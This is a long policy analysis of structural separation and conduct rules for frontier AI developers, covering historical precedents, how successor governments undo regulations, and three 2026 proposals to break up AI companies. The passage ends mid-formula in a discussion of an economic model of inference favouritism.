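# Structural Separation and Conduct Rules for Frontier AI Developers When Governments Change

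## Structural limits, conduct rules, and how governments undo them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments concerned about these companies' power, or the damage their models could do, can limit them in two broad ways. They can restrict what one company may own, for example by forbidding a firm to hold both data centres and AI models. Or they can regulate behaviour instead, by requiring developers to test a model before release, report serious incidents, or sell to rivals on the same terms they give themselves.

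Legislators and regulators tried structural separation and conduct rules on railroads, banks, telephone companies and software makers before anyone proposed them for AI, and later governments undid many of those measures. Most of the cases come from the United States, where control of the presidency, Congress or the agencies can pass to the other party every few years. This turnover makes it hard to regulate a technology whose risks may last for decades, because even an excellent rule does little good if the next administration can quickly cancel it.

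### Three kinds of rule

A company that owns a town's only covered market might rent out the stalls and also run its own fruit stall there. The other fruit sellers would have reason to worry, because their landlord is also their competitor and could put them in the dark corner by the bins.

The town council could ban the owner of the hall from running any stall in it. That is structural separation: a legal ban on one owner holding two specified kinds of business. The company would have to sell either the hall or the stall, and lawyers call such a forced sale a divestiture. A milder council could let the company keep both, provided that it ran the fruit stall as a distinct unit, with its own manager and accounts, and stopped the hall's staff from passing it information about the other traders. That is functional separation. (In banking, where the protected unit is the one that holds ordinary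 people's deposits, the usual name is ring-fencing.)

A conduct rule applies to how a company acts, whatever it owns. For example, a town council could require a company that runs a market to offer every trader the same rent and the same choice of pitches, which would be a nondiscrimination rule. It could also ban the sale of spoiled fruit, which would be a safety rule. Writers on competition policy mostly have nondiscrimination rules in mind, but testing and incident-reporting duties for frontier AI developers are much closer to safety rules.

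In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, the legal scholar Lina Khan (2019) describes how six firms came to own 90% of America's anthracite coal by 1900, while the railroads controlled both the mines and the tracks. The railroads would not supply independent mines with enough cars. Congress had already outlawed this kind of favouritism, but it continued, so the Hepburn Act of 1906 forbade railroads to carry goods they had mined or made themselves. The act exempted timber, as several senators had urged.

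### The four layers of AI

The AI supply chain has more stages than that of coal and rail. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides it into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application. When the paper was written, it used the model GPT-4, which ran in data centres belonging to Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. Those data centres used chips that Nvidia had designed and the Taiwanese firm TSMC had manufactured.

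Few companies compete in the lower layers. According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *After the AI Crash* (2026), Nvidia may hold up to 95% of the market for AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take 63% of cloud revenue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take 88% of model revenue, but that figure comes from a venture capital firm's report on business customers, so it is weak evidence about consumer use.

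Some firms own several layers, which economists call vertical integration. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, contrasts Google, which is present in every layer, with Anthropic, which makes models and applications but depends largely on other companies for computing power and distribution. Partial ties complicate this contrast, because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic buys computing from them.

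A firm that controls one layer of the AI supply chain can favour its own business in the next. A chip supplier can do this mostly by choosing whom to serve during a shortage. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes a period when demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply and AI developers waited months for time on cloud servers, so Nvidia's choice of customers could affect who won the AI race. A cloud company can do much the same with server time. For instance, Microsoft could give OpenAI, in which it has a stake, better access to Azure than it gives OpenAI's competitors.

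Model companies have subtler ways to disadvantage competitors. Many startups pay for software access to someone else's model and build applications on it, while the model's owner sells competing applications. The owner can charge a startup more than it charges its own product team, give that team early access to a better version, copy the startup's idea, or cut the startup off.

Much of this literature describes what firms have the means and motive to do, and there are fewer documented cases. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends “Net Neutrality for AI”* mentions a case study of one startup that a model provider treated unfairly. Integration may also bring benefits, since a company that designs chips and models together can fit each to the other. Narechania and Sitaraman accept this, and they leave open whether integration or competition does more for application developers.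 They add that a company's technical arguments for integration are hard to separate from its financial interest in it.

### Five legal forms and how to undo them

Whatever kind of rule a government chooses, it must also choose a legal form, and its successor's task depends heavily on that choice.

Only the legislature can repeal a statute, and it must pass another one to do so. In the United States that normally takes majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. Most bills also need sixty of the hundred senators to end debate, so the party in power usually has to win over some of its opponents. Congress can instead leave a statute on the books and forbid an agency to spend money carrying out the rules made under it.

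An agency rule is a regulation with the force of law that a body such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues under powers Congress has given it. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that to repeal a rule, an agency must in effect make a new one. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and publishes a final version, which generally cannot take effect for another thirty days. Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration?* puts the typical time for this process at around a year. Lawsuits follow, and the agency must show a court that the new policy fits the statute and has good reasons behind it. It must also address earlier factual findings that contradict its new position and consider people who had relied on the old rule. The agency cannot simply suspend the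 old rule in the meantime, because courts have generally treated suspension as a form of repeal.

A new government can more quickly undo rules that the outgoing administration finished late. New presidents routinely order agencies to withdraw rules that have not yet appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *How to Undo the Trump Era Regulatory Rollbacks to Redo Environmental Protection* (2024) notes that Congress can also strike down recent rules by simple majority in both chambers. The president must still sign the resolution, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule without new authority from Congress. A rule finished in the last months of a presidency is therefore easier for the next Congress to overturn. Guidance documents, in which agencies explain how they read the law, offer even less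 protection, because an agency can generally withdraw them without outside approval.

Court decrees come out of lawsuits. Many are consent decrees, which are settlements between the government and a company that a court supervises and can modify. A new administration cannot cancel a decree itself and has to ask the judge to end it. The Paramount decrees, which followed a 1948 Supreme Court decision, forced the big film studios to give up either their distribution businesses or their cinemas, and barred some of them from returning to the cinema business without the court's permission. They lasted until August 2020, when a federal judge granted the Justice Department's November 2019 request to end them. The weakness of a decree is that it ordinarily binds only the companies in the case, so a studio founded in 1990 was free to buy cinemas.

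An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a president can undo one with a signature. *Rollbacks and Repeals* (2024), a client guide from the law firm K&L Gates, states, "Every president is free to repeal or modify any executive order." Barack Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention facilities in his first week in office, and Donald Trump revoked that instruction by executive order in 2018.

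Last comes the voluntary commitment, a promise that a company makes in public, usually because officials have asked for it. There is nothing to repeal. The new government stops asking, and the company decides whether to carry on. (It may also stop while the old government is still in office, which makes political turnover only one of the dangers.)

Officials can get around all of these procedures by leaving a rule in place but not enforcing it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should ordinarily presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, so opponents have little basis to sue. The closest example in the material on technology is the government's case against IBM. Under Lyndon Johnson, the Justice Department sued to break up the company, and it dropped the suit 13 years later under Ronald Reagan. The parallel is imperfect because this was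 a lawsuit rather than a rule, but it shows how much can depend on officials' willingness to continue. Legislators can limit the problem by giving private parties the right to sue. Non-enforcement also does not bind the next government, which can start enforcing the rule again as soon as it takes office.

### The case for each approach

Advocates of separation argue that it needs less continuous supervision. Khan bases this argument on how hard favouritism is to detect. When the FCC restricted telephone companies' entry into data processing, it said that the subtle forms of favouritism were "numerous and difficult to detect", and that even the victim might not know. A regulator enforcing a nondiscrimination rule has to find these acts one by one. Under a separation, the regulator only has to check whether the company owns the forbidden business. Khan also cites Comcast, which violated the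 conditions regulators set when they let it buy NBC.

This argument also applies to political turnover. Once a company has sold its cloud business, the two firms have separate shareholders and managers, and they will still be independent when a less interested regulator takes over. That regulator might let them merge again, but a merger takes money, time and a willing partner, whereas a company can break a neglected nondiscrimination rule by changing a price.

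The rule separating railroads from coal companies needed policing for at least its first fourteen years. After 1906 the Attorney General had to sue six companies that had kept their coal. In 1909 the Supreme Court allowed a railroad to carry the coal of a genuinely distinct company in which it held shares, and courts then spent years deciding what "distinct" meant. A 1915 case involved a coal company that shared directors and an office building with the railroad, and whose president was also the railroad's vice president. A 1920 case involved a holding company that owned both businesses. These disputes were about shareholdings and directors, though, which are easier to discover than slow deliveries of coal cars. The many minority stakes in AI companies today would raise the same questions immediately.

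Separation also doesn't stop a cloud company with no models of its own from overcharging some customers or refusing to serve them. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore treat nondiscrimination rules as both a complement and an alternative to separation.

Supporters of conduct rules argue that if the worry is that a model will help someone build a weapon, a rule that requires testing for that ability addresses the worry directly, while a rule about who owns the data centre does not obviously address it. Sitaraman and Narechania themselves suggest, in the policy brief *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, that regulators could license certain models for safety, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medical systems that contain AI. Khan also concedes that a ban on ownership prohibits harmless combinations along with harmful ones.

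Conduct rules are also easier to adjust. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Rethinking the Banking-Commerce Divide* argues that the American separation of banking from other business suited an age of isolated community banks and now holds back chartered banks while technology firms offer bank-like services. This is an advocacy group's view of one industry, but the danger of a separation becoming outdated is greater in AI, where the boundary between two layers could move within a year or two.

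If a regulator can tighten a testing rule as models improve, a successor can loosen it by the same procedure. Thomas Lambert, a law professor who prefers ordinary antitrust enforcement, argues that conduct rules require more information than regulators usually have, and that an agency with permanent oversight of an industry is open to political pressure and to capture by the firms it oversees.

### Telling the kind of rule from its legal form

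Comparing how long past separations and conduct rules lasted is misleading, because the two tend to come in different legal forms. Of the five separation regimes Khan studies, two were statutes, two were agency rules and one was an antitrust remedy. She lists four more that she does not examine, and three of those were statutes, which makes five out of nine. Conduct rules have often come from agencies. If the separations turn out to have lasted longer, that may simply be because statutes are hard to repeal.

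The way to separate the two explanations is to look for structural rules outside statutes and for conduct rules inside them. Examples of every combination exist:

| | Statute | Agency rule | Court decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structural** | Railroads may not carry their own coal (1906) | Television networks may not take a financial interest in independent producers' programmes (1970) | Film studios may not own both distribution and cinemas (from 1948) |
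| **Conduct** | Railroads may not favour some shippers over others (1887) | Broadband companies may not favour some internet traffic over other traffic (2015) | AT&T must license its patents to other companies (1956) |

Two of these cases don't fit the idea that structural limits outlast conduct rules. The FCC made the television rule, which was structural, and later repealed it. The 1887 ban on favouring shippers was a conduct rule, and Congress kept that general approach to the railroads until deregulation began in the 1970s. The AT&T decree, as Corrigan notes, also barred the company from industries outside telecommunications, so the court imposed a conduct rule and a structural one on the same company on the same day.

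Even a well-matched comparison has another problem, since legislators do not choose at random which rules to write into statute. The Hepburn Act passed the Senate by 71 votes to 3. A rule with that much support might have lasted in any legal form, because few later politicians would have wanted to attack it.

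## Three proposals to separate AI businesses by ownership

The three 2026 proposals to separate AI businesses have far less support than the Hepburn Act, which 71 senators voted for. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published one as a chapter in its paper on a future AI crash. Senator Bernie Sanders included another in a bill that had no cosponsors when he introduced it (Fortune, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has released the third as a legislative framework but hasn't yet introduced a bill.

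Each plan would break up large AI companies, but they would separate different businesses. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and operates a search engine. The Sanders bill would keep the first three under one owner and separate the search engine. The Vanderbilt plan would keep Gemini with the search engine and separate the chips and data centres.

### How the idea reached AI

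Khan's 2019 article predates ChatGPT and covers online platforms such as Amazon's marketplace. Khan found that, besides fair competition, legislators wanted separation to stop companies from spending protected profits on entry into new markets, to keep trouble in one business from bringing down another, and to keep the media diverse. The aim affects where a drafter will split a company. Someone worried about favouritism will split it where it supplies its own rivals, and someone worried about a financial collapse will split it wherever money passes between its businesses.

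Narechania and Sitaraman applied the idea to AI in a draft of October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They thought the most useful separation was between cloud computing and the models and applications that run on it. A cloud company would own no models or applications, and would sell computing capacity to anyone for any purpose, much as a power company sells electricity. They expected cloud companies to improve their cloud service once they had no products of their own running on it. They were less sure about separating chips from cloud computing. In a footnote to the published article, they allow that regulators may find it better to keep the two together, in which case one company could own both but still no models or applications.

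Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* later broadened the idea to separation between the layers of the AI supply chain. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, proposes several measures. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists bans on cloud companies making models, on chip designers investing in AI developers, and on model companies entering other AI markets. It also suggests making the big technology firms sell their cloud businesses, and keeping them out of energy companies and data centres. Singh's *Breaking Up Big Tech* goes further on data than any of the 2026 plans, because it would also separate data as its own layer beside cloud and "intelligence".

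### Shares and contracts that tie AI companies together

Cloud and chip companies now own large parts of the developers they supply. After Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.7% of the company and Google held 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon built up its stake in 2023 and 2024 by lending Anthropic money through notes that it could exchange for stock at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, while the public paid $83 a share. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8% if it converted the rest of its notes. Seven chip and cloud suppliers, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, also agreed to buy a total of $26 billion of stock.

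*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the Amazon and Google stakes at more than $300 billion at the offer price. Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI of their own. However, their shares give them hardly any formal power. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the stock generally has no votes and that an entity named Founder LLC is projected to hold 50.1% of the voting power.

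Contracts also tie Anthropic to cloud companies. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Sales of its models through cloud companies' online marketplaces made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the share prospectus, puts the company's total commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion.

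OpenAI has a similar set of owners. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), a minor source, gives Microsoft 27% and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation 26%, but these figures probably predate a funding round in February. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in that round, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $30 billion each. If the older percentages do predate the round, it cut Microsoft's share to about 23%. Amazon's $50 billion, paid in full, would buy about 6%. Amazon therefore has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI while it trains its own Nova models. OpenAI itself owns stakes in the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave.

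Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, suspects that the big companies stop short of control only because control would alarm regulators. This is a guess about motive, but the holdings fit it. A law that banned a cloud company from *controlling* an AI developer would still allow nearly all of these stakes.

### Vanderbilt's cut between software and hardware

Asad Ramzanali's Vanderbilt paper proposes "A Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated commercial banks from investment banks. Ramzanali is mainly worried about a financial crash. Chip and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on chips and cloud computing, and profits from older businesses such as search and online shopping help to fund the investment. If the developers fail, their suppliers lose customers and investments at once. Ramzanali argues that independent suppliers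 would have much less reason to subsidise AI, and that developers would have to convince investors who weren't also selling them something.

His evidence for a coming crash is already out of date. The March 2026 paper cited a forecast that Anthropic would make its first small profit no sooner than 2029. According to Mowshowitz's account of the October prospectus, Anthropic was already profitable, and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was a positive $3.9 billion. The worry about shared exposure has held up better, because suppliers have bought even more stock since March.

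Under the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator plan, Congress would pass a statute with one rule. A company that develops AI models, or software that uses AI, could not own data centres, chip factories or power plants, nor the businesses that run or design them, such as cloud computing and chip design. Developers could still buy computing from cloud companies as ordinary customers. The paper gives examples of what would follow:

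- Nvidia would sell its dozens of investments in companies that make models and applications.
- OpenAI would leave its data-centre joint ventures, such as Stargate, and sell its stakes in AMD and CoreWeave. It would keep its coding product, Codex, and its startup fund.
- Alphabet, Google's parent company, would probably stay a software firm and give up Google Cloud along with its chip, energy, connectivity and data-centre divisions.
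- Amazon would split into AWS, which would take the chips, energy and data centres but no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, and Amazon.com, which could keep an AI model named Nova Act.
- Microsoft would spin off its cloud business, Azure, with the data centres, chips and energy.
- SpaceX would undo its merger with the AI developer xAI, or else give up its plan for data centres in space.

Ramzanali sketches a finer version that would separate chips, cloud, models and applications, and an even finer one with ten kinds of business. He doesn't propose splitting models from applications for now, because those markets are still changing and companies build some of their most innovative products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, on their own models. A startup that pays OpenAI for access to a model would therefore still compete with its supplier. The paper relies on conduct rules where it doesn't separate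 businesses. It proposes a nondiscrimination rule for model companies, similar duties for cloud and chip companies, and a new agency to enforce them.

Its one-sentence rule would need much more work before it could become law. "Software that uses or embeds AI" describes products at almost every large company, and the paper sets no minimum size. A bank that writes its own AI fraud-detection software and runs it in its own data center would break the rule. The rule forbids software companies to own hardware but doesn't clearly forbid hardware companies to own software, although the sales listed for Nvidia depend on that. The list omits the models Nvidia trains, and it omits Meta, which Ramzanali names as a vertically integrated firm.

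### The Sanders bill's cut around AI

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June 2026. Its main purpose is to put half of the AI industry under public ownership. Each large AI company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares that would give the Treasury 50% of its stock, and the shares would go into a public fund. A summary of the act estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion, enough to pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

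Section 4 requires companies with both AI and other businesses to separate them, so that this tax gives the public shares in the AI business only. Without the separation, the public's half of Alphabet would include half of YouTube.

The bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a figure the Treasury would adjust every year as training methods improved. The training threshold applies only to models, so a company that rents out AI data centres is covered on its receipts alone, even if it has never trained a model.

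The other definitions are broad. A data centre counts if it is used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts, regardless of use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling. Robotics includes commercial machines that use AI to operate even partly without direct human control, so a manufacturer with large sales of self-steering tractors would probably have to separate them from its ordinary tractors.

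The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer law, would have to make every covered company complete the separation within 90 days of the bill becoming law. A company that crossed the threshold later would have 90 days from that point. An AI company would have to meet five tests:

- It conducts no business outside AI.
- It holds no shares in other kinds of business and gives them no credit or other financing.
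- It is "not held by any entity engaged in any business other than" AI.
- It shares no officer or director with any entity that is not itself a covered AI company.
- It takes part in no joint venture with such an entity.

None of the bill's tests stops a company from owning chips, cloud computing, models and applications together, which is the vertical integration that Narechania and Sitaraman wanted to end. The bill may even let AI companies hold shares in one another, provided they have no other business.

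FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) records that the Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later step. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and Sanders will have to introduce it again. President Trump has also proposed that the government take shares in AI companies, but his proposal, as Fortune reports it, does not include a break-up. Fortune also reports that Sanders had not discussed the bill with the White House.

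Elections would affect the fund more directly than they would affect the separation. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would nominate the commissioners for five-year terms, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party. A change of party in Congress would therefore gradually change who voted half the shares of every large AI company, even if the statute were never amended.

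### Jayapal's licence

Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would create a licensing system with separation among its conditions. She modelled it partly on the charters that allow national banks to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies' charters. Charters would need fresh approval every ten years.

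Under Jayapal's framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, a separation similar to Vanderbilt's. Jayapal would also separate AI from the big consumer platforms by barring chartered companies from search and social media. Chartered companies could not own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would also forbid interlocking boards, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals.

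Her reasons are broader than Ramzanali's. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argues that separation would keep AI from being "baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses" and stop developers from training it on data those platforms collect about people. In 2021 she introduced a similar bill, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that gave them conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but it never became law.

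Most of the charter's other terms are conduct rules. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. Companies would need an emergency shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could trigger, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Existing state laws would stay in force, according to *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026).

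A charter doesn't have to involve separation. *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (Hodges and Cochrane 2025), by two analysts at the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposes voluntary charters that states or the federal government could offer. A company that accepted one would get some protection from lawsuits in return for meeting standards on matters such as child safety, and could keep everything it owned. If xAI took a Texas charter, California could not impose conflicting rules on the subjects the charter covered. Licensing thus has some appeal to both parties, which may matter if Congress ever negotiates over a charter bill, where the ownership rules would be the obvious thing to trade away.

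The difficulty of passing legislation normally protects existing statutes when political control changes. The ten-year renewal would also make that difficulty a threat to large developers, because their right to operate would run out unless Congress acted. A majority could withhold a charter from a company it disliked for reasons unrelated to safety.

The framework's biggest gap is that it doesn't define "AI company". Jayapal has partly filled that gap. When an interviewer asked her on 1 December whether AWS would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, she said it would, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). Amazon has its headquarters in her Seattle district.

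### Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI under each plan

The table shows the likeliest result for each company, and some of the entries depend on how a regulator would read loose wording.

| | Vanderbilt plan | Sanders bill | Jayapal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet** | Keeps search and Gemini; gives up cloud, chips and data centres | Search goes one way; Gemini, AI chips and AI data centres go the other | Search, Gemini and infrastructure probably need three owners |
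| **Amazon** | Shop and Nova models in one company; cloud and chips in another | Shop in one company; Nova, AI chips and AI data centres in another | Gives up either cloud or AI systems; may also have to leave retail |
| **Amazon's Anthropic shares** | AWS may not hold them; the shop perhaps could | Shop may not hold them; an AI-only company perhaps could | Sells them |
| **OpenAI** | Leaves data-centre ventures; sells shares in suppliers | Stays in one piece but loses many of its investors | Keeps its models, gives up infrastructure, needs approval from Congress |

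Alphabet would have trouble with the Sanders bill because its search engine relies on its AI and data centres. Google now shows AI-written summaries above about a fifth of its search results, and a separate search company would have to buy those from outside. Any large, liquid-cooled data centre it kept to run the search engine would meet the bill's definition of an AI data centre. The bill doesn't settle whether advertising sold on search pages would then count as receipts from an AI business. If it did, the search company could also be a covered AI company.

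The Vanderbilt plan is simpler for Alphabet, but nothing in it would clearly stop Alphabet from keeping its 13.7% of Anthropic after selling its hardware. Google's remaining business would then own Gemini and a large stake in one of Gemini's main competitors. Ordinary merger law would have to deal with that, because separating layers doesn't prevent common ownership within a layer.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts shops, hospitals and government records as well as AI. The Vanderbilt plan would move all of it into one new company. The first of the Sanders tests would not allow that, because an AI company may not conduct any other business, so someone would have to divide AWS by deciding which buildings and customers belonged to AI. If one customer trained a model and another stored payroll files on servers in the same hall, the definition of a data centre would put the building on the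 AI side but would not settle what happened to the payroll storage business.

Under the Jayapal framework, Amazon's options depend on whether a cloud provider with no models needs a charter. If it does, Amazon could not keep both AWS and its retail business even after giving up AI, because chartered companies may not own retailers. If it does not, Amazon could comply by selling Nova and its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, and keep both businesses. Jayapal's answer in December is consistent with either reading.

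OpenAI would change least because it does little besides AI. All three plans would take away its interest in data centres or in some of its suppliers, but they would affect its shareholders more. Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank all have businesses outside AI and could not keep their shares under the Sanders bill. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board but is not a covered AI company, so the bill's ban on shared directors would force anyone on both boards to leave one. ChatGPT looks up answers on the web, and the Jayapal framework's ban on taking part in search might or might not cover this.

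### What "held by" would cover

The Sanders bill bars an entity with another line of business from holding an AI company, and it sets no minimum stake. Read literally, the ban covers Amazon's 14.7% of Anthropic. It also covers a pension fund with a few hundred shares, and every index fund, bank and venture capital firm that has invested in AI. Those are businesses too, so few public companies could comply.

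A court or the FTC might read "held by" to mean "controlled by", which would make the test much easier to meet. American banking law treats a company as controlling a bank once it has 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares. Amazon and Google would pass easily on that standard, because their Anthropic shares have no ordinary votes. This reading would therefore miss two of the most important ties in the industry, while the other would reach nearly everybody. The bill could have set a figure, as it does in its rules on companies that move abroad to avoid the tax, which use ownership of more than 50% of the stock "by vote or value". A similar clause in section 4, with a limit of perhaps 5% of the value, would catch Amazon and leave most small investors alone.

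The word "credit" has the same problem. A separated AI company could not give credit to a business of another kind, and a cloud provider gives a hospital credit when it lets the hospital pay its bill at the end of the month. The Jayapal framework's ban on "cross-equity stakes" has too little detail to test in this way. It might cover only shares that two companies hold in each other. In that case it would not cover Amazon's stake in Anthropic, since Anthropic is not known to own any of Amazon.

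### Whether 90 days is enough

Ninety days is very little time to divide AWS. Large companies usually need about a year to spin off a division, because they have to prepare separate accounts, divide staff and debts, and register the new company's shares. Congress gave railroads almost two years to comply with the Hepburn Act, and some still owned their coal when the deadline passed.

Selling the shares might be even harder. Amazon and Google would have to dispose of more than $300 billion of Anthropic stock in three months. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion in its history. Buyers who knew the deadline would offer low prices. The companies could avoid a sale by giving the shares to their own shareholders, but many of those shareholders are funds and banks, which a literal reading of "held by" would also exclude.

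The FTC would be short of time as well. An agency typically needs around a year to make a rule, but the bill gives the commission 90 days to decide what counts as an AI business, apply that definition to dozens of companies and check the results. Section 4 provides no extension, no waiver and no penalty of its own. The tax provisions are inconsistent about companies that miss the deadline. One paragraph postpones the tax until a company has finished separating, but the next imposes it on the separated business at the deadline, even if that business does not yet exist.

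There is still a good political reason to hurry. A separation that took four years could be half finished when a new president took office, and the new administration's easiest option would be to stop. A deadline of eighteen months or two years would give companies a realistic amount of time and still fit within one presidential term, if Congress passed the law early in it. Neither the Vanderbilt plan nor the published accounts of Jayapal's framework include a deadline.

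### Whether contracts would rebuild the tie

If Amazon sold all its Anthropic shares and AWS became an independent company, Anthropic would still be committed to spending at least $110 billion with AWS by 2036. AWS would want its biggest customers to survive, so in a server shortage it would have a strong reason to serve Anthropic before a startup with a one-year contract. Much of the favouritism that worries advocates of separation could therefore continue without shared ownership.

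Some of the tie would disappear, though. AWS would no longer gain when Anthropic's stock rose, so it would have less reason to subsidise the company, and such subsidies are Ramzanali's main concern. It would no longer have its own competing model, so it would lose a motive for steering marketplace customers away from Anthropic's products. A contract also ends eventually, and both sides can renegotiate it.

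The three plans put few limits on contracts. Vanderbilt's expressly permits them. The Sanders bill forbids credit and joint ventures with businesses outside AI but doesn't limit sales of computing, and there is little reason for it to, since it lets one company own both data centres and models. Jayapal would ban exclusive bundling, but Anthropic's deal with AWS doesn't appear to be exclusive, since Anthropic also buys computing from Google and Microsoft. A drafter who wanted to loosen these ties further could limit how long a computing contract may last, or how much of a cloud company's capacity one customer may reserve. Those would be conduct rules, and a regulator would have to keep reviewing the contracts to enforce them.

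## Which AI risks a separation would reach

Ownership affects some of the dangers of frontier AI much more than others. For instance, a law that made Amazon sell its Anthropic shares would weaken Amazon's reason to subsidise the company. But if Anthropic's next model could help someone attack a power grid, it could still do so after the sale.

### Suppliers' money and the race between labs

Frontier AI developers compete to release the most capable model, so a developer that spends three extra months on safety work may lose customers to one that doesn't. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of these developers, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse.

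Suppliers speed up this race by helping to pay for it. Amazon and Nvidia, for instance, promised nearly three quarters of OpenAI's new investment in February. Such investors can sometimes get their shares at a discount. Suppose a chip company puts $10 billion into a lab, the lab spends it all on the company's chips, and the chips cost $3 billion to make. The chip company has then given up $3 billion for $10 billion of shares. An investor with nothing to sell would have paid the full price, and would probably have asked harder questions first. (The discount disappears during a shortage, because the chip company could have sold the same chips to someone else.)

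Separating hardware from software would end these deals. It would probably slow the labs that still lose money, but it would have less effect on Anthropic, which has sold shares to the public and generates cash from its operations. The Vanderbilt plan would also let Alphabet keep subsidizing Gemini heavily with search advertising revenue, which the Sanders bill would prevent.

None of the plans would remove the main motive for racing, which is that the lab with the best model wins customers, whoever owns its shares. The plans also would not affect the acceleration that worries Amodei most. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because labs now use AI to build the next generation of AI.

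### Losses that spread from one company to another

Ramzanali fears that a failing lab would drag down its suppliers. Amazon is the clearest example, because its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $150 billion at the offer price in November. If Anthropic failed, Amazon's shop and warehouses would belong to a much weaker company.

Separation has a fairly clear benefit here. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would no longer own the shares, and Amazon's retail business would no longer share a balance sheet with AWS. Someone would still own the shares, but a loss does less damage when it is spread across thousands of funds than when it falls on a company that other businesses depend on.

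After a separation, AWS would still depend on its long computing contract with Anthropic. If Anthropic alone got into trouble, AWS could rent the servers to another customer. In a general AI crash it could not, and it would no longer have Amazon's retail profits to fall back on. The Sanders bill, which lets one company own both models and data centres, would do more to protect the rest of the economy from AI companies' losses than to protect AI companies from one another's losses.

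### Customers who depend on a competitor

A cloud company that owns no models has no model of its own to favour. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when favouritism pays, using a mathematical model of one company that sells access to an AI model and also competes with its customers. (Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.)

The provider sells access to a number of identical independent developers and runs its own application alongside theirs. Each application's quality depends partly on the service it gets from the provider, such as speed and reliability, and partly on its developer's own effort. The provider moves first. It sets the price of access and chooses how good a service to give itself and its rivals, who then decide whether to enter the market. Finally the applications compete for consumers. In this set-up the provider gives its rivals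 worse service than it gives itself whenever

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × r × η ÷ q

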